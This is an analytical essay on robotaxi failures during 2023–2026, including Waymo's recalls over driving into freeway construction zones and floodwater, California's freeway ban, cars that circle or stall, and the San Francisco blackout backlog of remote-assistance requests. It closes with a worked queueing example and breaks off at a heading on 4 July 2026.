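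In July 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to protest against the cars blocking buses and emergency vehicles. The car would switch on its hazard lights and stay where it was until someone took the cone off. The activists posted videos and encouraged others to copy them, while Waymo called it vandalism. A few weeks later, California's utilities regulator voted to let Waymo and Cruise expand.

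The videos don't show how the software interpreted the cone. It may have detected an obstacle touching the front of the car, or a blocked sensor. Either way, stopping was cautious and defensible, because an unexplained object on the bonnet could mean that the car has just hit something. Three months later a Cruise car hit someone and caused the worst of the harm by moving off again.

A robotaxi that stops when protesters put a traffic cone on its bonnet does not necessarily lack common sense, because it has no way to remove the cone. A human driver would recognise the prank, get out and take the cone off. Even a car that understood the prank could only drive off with the cone loose or wait for help. The protest did show how easily a stranger can disable a robotaxi, and that the company may have to send someone to remove the cone.

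### Wet concrete

In mid-August 2023, days after the regulator's vote, a Cruise car drove into freshly poured concrete on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco and got stuck. The city's public works department said cones marked off the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block. Cruise confirmed that its car had entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. The city expected the company to pay for the repair.

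A car can't easily tell wet concrete from dry. Fresh concrete is flat, grey and roughly level with the road, so lidar measures nothing unusual, and a slight sheen is almost the only difference the cameras can pick up. But the car didn't need to identify the surface, because the cones and flags marked the area as closed.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the system missed the cones and workers (a perception failure) or detected them but didn't infer that the street was closed (an interpretation failure). An interpretation failure seems more likely, because developers train their systems to detect cones and people from the start.

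### From a row of cones to a closed lane

Working out what a row of traffic cones means is much harder for a driverless taxi than detecting the cones. Cones are among the easier objects to detect because they are bright orange, have a standard shape and often carry reflective bands.

To close the right-hand lane of a freeway, workers set out cones in a diagonal line, called a taper, that starts at the lane's outer edge and moves traffic to the left. The cones then follow the lane line to the end of the work zone. For a 12-foot lane at 65 mph, US federal guidance recommends a taper about 780 feet long, with cones no more than 65 feet apart. Along the rest of the closed lane, the gaps can be up to 130 feet, about eight times the length of a car. A car can pass between two cones without coming near either, so a system that treats cones only as obstacles would classify the closed lane as open.

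To infer the closure, the system has to group widely spaced cones into a single line and decide which side of it is closed. The cones look the same from both sides, so it needs other evidence, such as an illuminated arrow, the workers' vehicles or the direction of the taper, the diagonal line of cones where the closure begins. A car that joins the freeway from a ramp beyond the taper doesn't pass that diagonal line. The system also has to treat the lane as closed in the gaps between the cones, for as far as the row continues, and ignore cones that don't mark a closure, such as one that has fallen off a lorry or a stack on the back of a works truck.

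Planning software can also favour a closed lane, which may be empty while traffic in the next lane is slow and dense. If the software gives higher scores to paths that keep well away from other vehicles, the closed lane will score well unless the penalty for entering it outweighs that benefit.

Maps can make the problem worse. Fox News notes that a driverless car has to adjust when its map no longer matches the road. Waymo's software treats the map as a starting assumption, which helps when the sensor data are noisy. At road works, however, a map that was accurate on every earlier trip is wrong, and a few small, scattered cones mark the current layout. If the software gives the map too much weight, it will treat the cones as clutter on an open road.

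A driverless taxi has fewer chances to correct a mistake at a closed ramp than along a long row of cones. It may pass only one or two signs before the ramp, and once it is on the ramp it can't safely reverse. But highway agencies schedule many closures in advance, so an operator can remove the ramp from its cars' routes before any car gets near.

Remote assistance is also less useful on a freeway. On a city street, a car can wait while remote staff tell it which lane a row of cones closes. At 65 mph, a car covers about 95 feet a second, so it would travel nearly 480 feet during a five-second wait, probably past the point where it had to choose a lane.

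### Recall 26E035

In November 2025, Waymo became the first robotaxi company to offer rides on freeways, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. One of its cars entered a closed freeway section in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

#### Phoenix and the Bay Area

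According to Waymo's recall filing, its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into "pre-planned" construction zones. This was probably a perception failure, although "did not recognize" could also mean that the cars detected the signs without connecting them to the ramps ahead. There was probably a support failure too, because Waymo could have kept its cars off those ramps if the closures were planned in advance.

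Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. These measures did not prevent the Bay Area events four weeks later, when cars next to a closed lane drove into it between the cones.

Waymo does not say whether the seven cars entered at the same place. Seven entries in one day, after months of freeway service, suggest that they did, and that the software repeatedly failed on the same layout. The five entries in Phoenix on 19 April suggest the same. If so, a quick response to the first entry at each site could have kept the later cars away.

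The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the cars drove past flashing lights, signs and cones, and that one rider expected to die. Waymo offered three free rides. Wilkins describes a San Francisco couple whose Waymo accelerated through a construction zone in May with the police behind it. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) quotes Waymo's much milder description, "an area of improvement".

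The usual count of 13 events may be too low. Waymo wrote that its committee considered "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving in May, but it did not describe the others.

#### Wrong priority or failed recognition

Waymo blamed the defect on its cars giving too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. In the chronology, however, Waymo mentions wrong priorities only for the Bay Area, and for Phoenix it mentions only signs that its cars did not recognise. The priority explanation therefore applies to at most seven of the 13 events.

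A priority failure is also unlikely to be the whole explanation for those seven. In a priority failure, the car detects that the lane is closed but enters it anyway to avoid something it ranks as worse, such as a lorry drifting towards it. It should then slow down and leave the closed lane as soon as it can. But Waymo describes cars that "enter and drive at speed", and NHTSA (2026) used similar words when it acknowledged the recall. A car that keeps up its speed past workers and machinery has probably not detected the closure. Most likely, a hazard or dense traffic made the closed lane look better, and the car then stayed there because it did not recognise that the lane was closed.

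#### The June remedy

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo recalled only the cars in its fleet that could drive on freeways with no one at the wheel, 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles in all.

In its 17 June filing, Waymo promised only that its software would get better at avoiding construction zones and detecting when a car was in one. It gave the details in an amended version on 2 July. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

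Slowing down and calling for help are useful only after a car has made the mistake. Including them was sensible, because a car at 25 mph is much less dangerous to a worker than one at 65, but it also suggests that Waymo did not expect the new software to recognise every closure.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, but did not finish updating the fleet until 29 June. The filing doesn't make clear whether Waymo sent only updated cars onto freeways during those four days.

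### The entries of October and November

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers, citing documents for the company's second recall over closed lanes, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury.

It's unclear how well the June software worked over the summer. Waymo's count starts on 1 October, more than three months after its cars returned to freeways. There may have been no entries before then, or Waymo may have reviewed only driving from that date on. More freeway driving could also have produced more entries without any change in the software. The published counts don't include the closures that the cars passed correctly.

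On 6 November, Waymo updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted by Wilkins. The word "exposure" suggests that the update was mainly meant to keep cars away from closures, and did less to help them interpret cones. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. The update had evidently not kept them away from the closure, and they could not recognise it themselves.

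The date is uncertain. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, they entered before the update, so it could not have prevented the mistake. But 9 November is more likely. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places the Route 101 entries in the previous week, and Rivers places them one day before a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break. There may also have been two separate groups of three.

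### California's freeway ban

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It announced the restriction six days later in an email, which Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

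The DMV called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the reason was "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. He cited the three cars near Burlingame on Route 101 and the attempt to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. He said both happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

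The DMV's argument therefore depends on Waymo's cars making the same mistake again after the company had identified the problem, restricted the cars, changed the software and returned them to freeways. The repeated mistake is a stronger reason for a ban than the traffic break alone would have been, because it casts doubt on Waymo's ability to tell when its cars are ready.

Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Nor did any of the 24 entries disclosed in the two recalls, but 24 is too few to be reassuring. If each entry had an independent 10% chance of hitting someone or something, there would still be about an 8% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. The entries probably weren't independent, since several cars seem to have entered the same closure, which makes the record even weaker evidence of safety.

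Waymo also argues in its defence that its cars have fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. As with school buses, that comparison doesn't show whether its cars make this particular mistake less often. Human drivers also wrongly enter work zones, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone, but no figures are available for how often they or Waymo's cars do so per closure passed.

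The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had interrupted Waymo's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

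### The second closed-lane recall

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 and a separate recall over police hand signals. According to Rivers, both appear to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with the sixth-generation driving system. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation. The wider recall means that the sixth generation has the defect despite its newer sensors, as one would expect if the main weakness is in how the software interprets closures. Wilkins reports that the eight incidents up to 6 November involved cars of both generations.

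Waymo said that its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it under "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal. But closed lanes are a routine part of freeway driving, and 11 entries in less than six weeks are too many to dismiss as rare events, although the arrangement of cones or traffic may have been unusual each time.

The new recall may also reveal more about the cause. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes it to the DMV, but his link leads to Waymo's recall filing, so the words are probably Waymo's. If so, Waymo has put recognition first and replaced the "and/or" it used in June with "and". One possible reason for the change is that the June software corrected how the cars ranked a construction zone against other hazards, but did not make them recognise one reliably. The wording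 is inconclusive, since "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognised the closure too late or ranked it too low.

When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo still had no software fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. Staying off freeways prevents these entries, but it is no evidence that the cars have become better at recognising a closure. It also doesn't help on city streets, where the cars still have to interpret cones, though usually at lower speeds.

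For a lasting fix, the software has to ignore a cone that doesn't mark a closure but stay out of a lane closed by a row of cones, even when the cones are 130 feet apart and the map shows the lane as open. Simply making the cars more wary of cones wouldn't be enough, because a car that brakes hard or stops for every stray cone would be a hazard on a freeway, where the traffic behind it may be doing 65 mph. To check the fix, Waymo would need to test the software on layouts that its engineers did not use in training, including closures that a car enters from a ramp, past the taper and most of the warning signs.

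## Floodwater

Flooded lanes often have no cones or other markers, unlike lanes closed by a crew, so a robotaxi, like a human driver, has to judge from the look of the water whether to go through. In 2026, Waymo's cars made mistakes both by entering floodwater and by stopping for it. In April, one drove into a flood in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. In November, several stopped at flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic, including some vehicles that could still have got through.

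### Why depth is hard to judge

Whether a car can cross floodwater depends mainly on the water's depth and speed. About a foot of fast-flowing water can carry a car away. But a robotaxi's sensors measure the water's surface. Cameras record colour, ripples and reflections, and muddy water hides the road from them completely. Smooth water seen from a low angle reflects most of the lidar's laser light away from the car, which leaves a gap in the data where the road should be. A thin film of rain can leave much the same gap as a deep pool.

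A driverless taxi's lidar views floodwater at a low angle because the car has to decide whether to stop while it is still some distance away. At 40 mph, a car braking gently on a wet road needs about 175 feet to stop. At that distance, the beam from a lidar seven feet above the ground meets the water at an angle of just over two degrees. The view improves as the car gets closer, but by then it may have to brake hard. Radar is little help in detecting the current, because it measures speed towards or away from the car, and a stream crossing the road moves sideways.

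The software therefore has to infer the depth, for example from how much of a kerb, a signpost or another car's wheels is still above water. In principle it can also use its stored map. If the map shows that the lowest point of an underpass is 18 inches below the water's edge, the water there is about 18 inches deep. This works only if the water is fairly still and the road is intact. Shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents, as the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* points out.

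### The car in Salado Creek

Waymo began service in San Antonio in February 2026. In early April, one of its empty cars became stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) dates this to about two weeks before the more serious case.

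On 20 April San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, WMMO (2026) reported. Another empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo was still trying to recover the car the following evening, according to FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026).

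The car had detected the water and slowed before driving in. In its recall filing, Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where its cars may slow without stopping for a flooded lane that could be impassable.

The best clue to the cause is that the problem was limited to faster roads. The speed limit doesn't affect the water's depth, but stopping is more dangerous on a faster road because a driver coming up behind at 40 mph may hit the stationary car. This suggests a priority failure, in which the software recognised that the water might be impassable but ranked stopping in a fast lane as worse than driving on. An interpretation failure is also possible, because a faster car has less time to observe the water and the software may have concluded that it was probably shallow.

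Waymo's management of the fleet also contributed. The earlier stranding had shown that its cars could get into trouble in San Antonio's floods, yet Waymo added the restrictions described in its recall only after losing a car. Its chronology for NHTSA starts on 20 April and omits the earlier stranding, possibly because that car was on a slower road. If so, the defect as Waymo defined it does not cover every way its cars can end up in floodwater.

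### Recall 26E026

On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles in the company's fleet that could drive without anyone at the wheel. The recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates the company's report to 1 May, but ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) gives 30 April.

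Waymo's interim remedy was in place on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. These measures make a car less likely to encounter a flood but don't change how it behaves when it encounters one.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its first report. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. As of early December, almost seven months later, no such report appears to be public, though Waymo may have submitted one. For its June recall over construction zones, by contrast, Waymo described the finished software about two weeks after its first filing.

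NHTSA's summary of the defect refers to "standing water", but the water that carried a car into a creek was flowing. This matters for the final remedy because software tested only on still pools might judge the depth correctly and still miss a dangerous current.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping for all water would be easy to program, but the cars would then halt at harmless puddles whenever it rained. The software has to weigh two mistakes against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the water is impassable. Stopping is the better choice when

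*p* × (cost of entering) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless stop).

The left side is the expected loss from driving on, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping for water the car could have crossed. If entering impassable water is *R* times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 1 / (1 + *R*). The numbers below are invented, and only their ratios matter.

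| | Slow street | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering impassable water | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of a needless stop | 1 | 10 |
| Ratio *R* | 200 | 20 |
| Stop if *p* is above | about 0.5% | about 4.8% |
| Expected cost of driving on if *p* is 2% | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost of stopping if *p* is 2% | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| Better choice if *p* is 2% | Stop | Drive on |

On these numbers, a car that estimated the risk at 2% would stop on the slow street but continue on the fast road, even with the same estimate. A car can therefore detect water, recognize that it might be impassable and still drive into it without a software malfunction.

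The calculation also separates the two possible causes in San Antonio. The software may have misinterpreted the water and so got *p* wrong, or it may have had the wrong priorities and so misjudged how bad each outcome would be. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software calculates anything like this, and a network trained from examples could make the same trade-off without calculating *p*.

A priority failure alone is harder to believe here. Water that can sweep a car into a creek should have a high *p*. At 50%, driving on makes sense only if a needless stop is at least as bad as losing the car in a flood, which is absurd even on a fast road. Unless its priorities were badly wrong, the software probably also underestimated the danger.

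If a low threshold makes a car stop at water with an estimated 2% chance of being impassable, and the estimate is accurate, 49 out of 50 such stops are needless. Other drivers will then see many robotaxis stuck in front of water that everyone else is crossing, even if stopping is the right choice each time.

The formula leaves out some better options, such as turning round, changing lanes or taking another street. It also leaves out slowing down for a closer look. Slowing down is sensible because it improves the view and shortens the stopping distance, but the car has to decide again before it reaches the water. The San Antonio car slowed down but still drove into the water.

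### Atlanta, one month later

A storm in Atlanta on 20 May 2026 showed the weakness of the interim remedy when an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo monitors National Weather Service alerts about possible flash flooding when planning its service, but TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the flood before the agency had issued any.

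Waymo said it had to recover only one car and the storm delayed "a handful" of others, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It also said the alerts were only one of the inputs it used. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, which no forecast would predict. Waymo didn't answer.

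One of the paper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo that afternoon. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. It first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. Finally, it got stuck in the right-hand lane under a bridge, while other cars moved more easily through shallower water on the left.

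These were probably different failures. A car that enters water at normal speed has most likely not detected it or has taken it for a wet road, whereas the San Antonio car slowed down. Under the bridge, the traffic in the next lane was good evidence of where the water was shallower, but the software apparently did not use it. The car park is the most awkward case for Waymo, because pulling over was meant to be the safe choice. Roads are usually highest in the middle so that rain drains to the sides, and a car heading for the kerb in a flood may therefore be heading for the deepest water.

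Twice in one trip, the car needed help to back out of a route it had chosen. Knudsen said that a customer service agent had to reverse it manually out of the car park and again from under the bridge. Waymo says that its remote staff normally only suggest paths, so the agent may have suggested a path for the car to reverse along, which would look the same to a passenger.

Human drivers did badly in the same storm, which left multiple vehicles submerged on the Downtown Connector, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

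Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without rides since April. The Miami Herald also lists Nashville among the suspensions. Service in Atlanta resumed before the end of the month. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer quoted in AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), called that premature and wanted companies to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather first. Her firm may have an interest in the matter, but Waymo still had no final remedy when it resumed service there.

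### San Francisco, 18 November

Six months later, a Waymo had the opposite problem when it stopped in front of floodwater on Oak Street in San Francisco. At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, water was spouting from manhole covers and had flooded two lanes. The car blocked one of the only lanes that were still passable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Julia Daniel, who filmed it, wrote that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Other Waymos apparently stalled on the same street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also reports traffic jams behind several of the company's cars.

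The Waymo seems to have stopped out of caution, which was reasonable because water coming up through a manhole can lift the cover and leave an open hole that no sensor on the car can detect. But it stopped where it blocked other drivers and did not find another way round. A person who didn't want to risk the water would probably have tried to turn off or get out of the lane.

At about the same time, Edward Frazer, a rider across town, posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over more than ten times because of flooded streets, and he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling. If he was right, rider support failed, but that doesn't show that the cars' own requests for help went unanswered, because different staff may handle them.

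Waymo paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m. It had followed the storm for hours and had already scaled back operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). But Frazer's ride must have begun around 8:50, so Waymo kept carrying passengers for up to two hours after its cars began having trouble. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists another Waymo disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, the same road where firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater that morning.

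The San Antonio defect concerns faster roads, and Waymo's description of it implies that the cars were already more willing to stop on slower streets. The stops on Oak Street are therefore not evidence that Waymo has fixed the defect. A fair test would need a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph or more.

| | Entering the water | Stopping in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | San Antonio, 20 April | Oak Street, San Francisco, 18 November |
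| What the car did | Slowed down and drove in | Stopped in a passable lane and stayed there |
| Harm | Waymo lost an empty car; a passenger could have drowned | Traffic backed up on a flooding street |
| Likely cause | Wrong priorities, probably with an underestimate of the danger | Caution, with no good plan for what to do next |
| Effect of a lower threshold for stopping | Fewer cases | More cases |

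If Waymo's engineers change the level of danger at which the car stops, they reduce one kind of failure but increase the other. To reduce both, they have to make the software estimate the danger more accurately and give the car a better option than driving into the water or stopping where it is.

Waymo can also avoid the choice by keeping its cars off the road. It had paused San Francisco service for a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025 (Small, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*, 2025). Five days after the Oak Street jam, it paused Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time because of forecast storms and unusually high tides. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, and Mayor Lurie welcomed the decision (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

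Pausing service is sensible when the forecast is accurate, but it would not have helped in Atlanta, where flooding began before the alert. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He expects Waymo to need more data on floods, probably including data from supervised manual driving. Staff could drive the cars around flooded streets, record sensor data and measure the depth of the water.

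## Cars that circle, freeze or stall together

Some robotaxis have circled a car park or sat through green lights with nothing obvious in their way. A single car doing this mostly annoys its passenger and the drivers behind it, but dozens stopping at once can block main roads for hours. When many stop together, the cause is usually something they all depend on, such as a data link or the office that handles their requests for help.

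### Cars that circle

On 9 December 2024, a Waymo taking Mike Johns to the airport began circling a car park in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, according to NBC DFW's *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles*. Johns, a technology entrepreneur, filmed his call to rider support. The agent told him to open the Waymo app and tried to pull the car over, but seemed to have trouble stopping it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). She said the car might have a "routing issue", Fortune (2025) reported.

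Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes and that it had since fixed the glitch. Johns first posted that he had missed his flight, then corrected the post to say he had almost missed it. In ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), he says he found the way out of the loop himself.

Waymo did not say what the glitch was, but ordinary route planning can produce a loop like this. A route planner scores each stretch of street, mainly by travel time, and picks the route with the lowest total. Separate software drives the car. Suppose the best route out of a car park is through exit A, but the driving software rules that exit out, perhaps because a parked van makes the gap look too narrow. The car drives past, and the planner calculates a new route. The best one still goes through exit A, after another lap. The scores haven't changed, so the car can repeat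 the lap indefinitely.

The car would break out of the loop if its software remembered failed attempts. Suppose exit A should take two minutes and exit B five. If the software adds two minutes to its estimate for exit A each time the car fails to take it, the estimate rises to four minutes after one failure and six after two, and the car then heads for exit B. This explanation is an inference from how route planners generally work, not a finding about Johns's car. The same loop would occur if the map showed an exit that didn't exist.

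On either explanation, the car may have detected everything around it correctly. A human driver would have realised after a lap or two that this way out wasn't working. The software failed to recognise this from its own recent driving, so the loop is closest to an interpretation failure. There was also a support failure, because the agent talking to the passenger could not promptly stop the car.

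Some later complaints about circling Waymos involve many cars visiting the same street. In November 2025 a Palo Alto resident named Baum complained that apparently empty Waymos kept driving round his neighbourhood. Waymo told the Mountain View Voice (2025) that tinted rear windows make it hard to see whether a car has passengers, and that any empty cars were probably on their way to a pickup or a parking place. In May 2026 a resident near Battleview Drive in Atlanta told WSB-TV that about 50 Waymos had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. ClubAlfa reported that as many as eight got stuck at once while trying to turn round in a cul-de-sac. Waymo said it had already fixed the routing.

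A memory in each car would not have prevented this, because a car that visits a cul-de-sac once has not failed. More likely, the software that positions empty cars rated the street as an efficient place to turn or wait, and sent one car after another without limiting the total. That is also an inference, and the figure of 50 is a neighbour's estimate that may count some cars more than once. If the inference is right, the remedy is a limit on visits per street, which only software that tracks the whole fleet can apply.

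### Cars that will not move off

A video posted on 20 May 2026 shows two Waymos stuck at a traffic light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that the woman behind them sat through ten green lights before she called the emergency number. Its headline gives the total wait as 50 minutes, but lights usually turn green every minute or two, so ten greens would account for only part of that time.

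The video doesn't show why the cars stayed put. They may have been waiting for an answer from remote staff, lost their data link or wrongly detected something in the junction. Whatever the cause, Waymo's support also failed, because nobody there resolved a stop that had lasted through several green lights. A simple safeguard would be an automatic alert whenever a car stays put at a green light with a clear road ahead, even if the car hasn't detected that it needs help.

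One stopped car can also hold up others from the same fleet. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, has seen Waymos travelling in a long line. He says in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that if the first "doesn't know what to do", the rest "turn into paperweights".

Cruise's cars were known for stalling in groups. In late June 2022, several stopped together on Gough Street in San Francisco and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees came to move them. On 11 August 2023, the day after California's utilities regulator let the company expand, about ten stalled in the North Beach district. Cruise said that a large event had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. If so, this was a support failure. Any operator that relies on mobile networks has the same problem, because crowds slow the network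 when the streets are hardest to drive in.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

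Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

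#### Counting the stops

The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the blackout area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes that the car cannot end without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says staff or responders had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

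The authority also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and The Star's article puts the number at nearly 1,600. Both figures seem to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Each car made almost two such stops on average.

Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each case. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo claimed confidentiality for all its data on stops and acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of blocked emergency vehicles (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It released the totals three weeks later, but not the durations or locations.

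*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the emergency, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. Seven of the records mention blocked public transport, including one transit vehicle delayed by 41 minutes. Stalled Waymos also hindered fire and ambulance crews three times. The agency thinks many incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency.

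Most of the city's reports are from between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new bookings, but it doesn't move a car waiting at a junction, and cars returning to a depot may have to cross more junctions with dark signals.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed the city six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

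#### The cause of the stalls

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout appeared to reveal an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is mostly right. The cars recognised most of the dark signals and waited when unsure, as Waymo had designed them to, and a support failure turned these cautious stops into long ones. But the rule that made the cars wait was part of the driving software, and Waymo had kept it while the fleet grew. Such a rule can jam a district when hundreds of cars request help, even if it is harmless with ten.

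The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Poor coverage may have lengthened some stops but is unlikely to be the main cause. Waymo blames the volume of requests, and nearly all the cars eventually drove on, which would be hard to explain if many had permanently lost contact.

### How a queue of questions grows

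A backlog of requests can build quickly. As a made-up example, suppose 40 remote staff each answer one request a minute, or 2,400 an hour in total, and a blackout raises the number of requests to 3,600 an hour. The backlog then grows by 1,200 an hour, so 600 requests are waiting after half an hour. Because staff clear 40 a minute, a car that sends a new request at that point waits 15 minutes.

If *a* is the number of requests arriving each hour and *s* the number that staff can answer, a request sent *t* minutes into the surge waits

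(*a* / *s* − 1) × *t* minutes.

Here *a* / *s* is 1.5, so every minute of the surge adds half a minute to the wait. The table shows what happens if the surge ends after 30 minutes and requests fall to 1,800 an hour.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
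| 90 | 0 | None |

A half-hour surge therefore causes delays for an hour and a half. A real backlog could last longer, because a car waiting at a junction blocks other cars, which may then send their own requests.

To keep up with the surge, the company would need 60 staff instead of 40, and the extra 20 would have little to do on a normal day. It could also cut requests by a third, which would stop the queue from growing, or answer the most urgent requests first. If a tenth of the requests come from cars blocking a junction, staff could answer those 360 an hour almost at once while the rest wait longer.

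Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent during the blackout. If each of the 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, and about 70 remote staff had been on duty, as in February 2026, each person would have had about 12 to answer, plus any from other cities.

### Crowds and flat batteries on 4 July 2026

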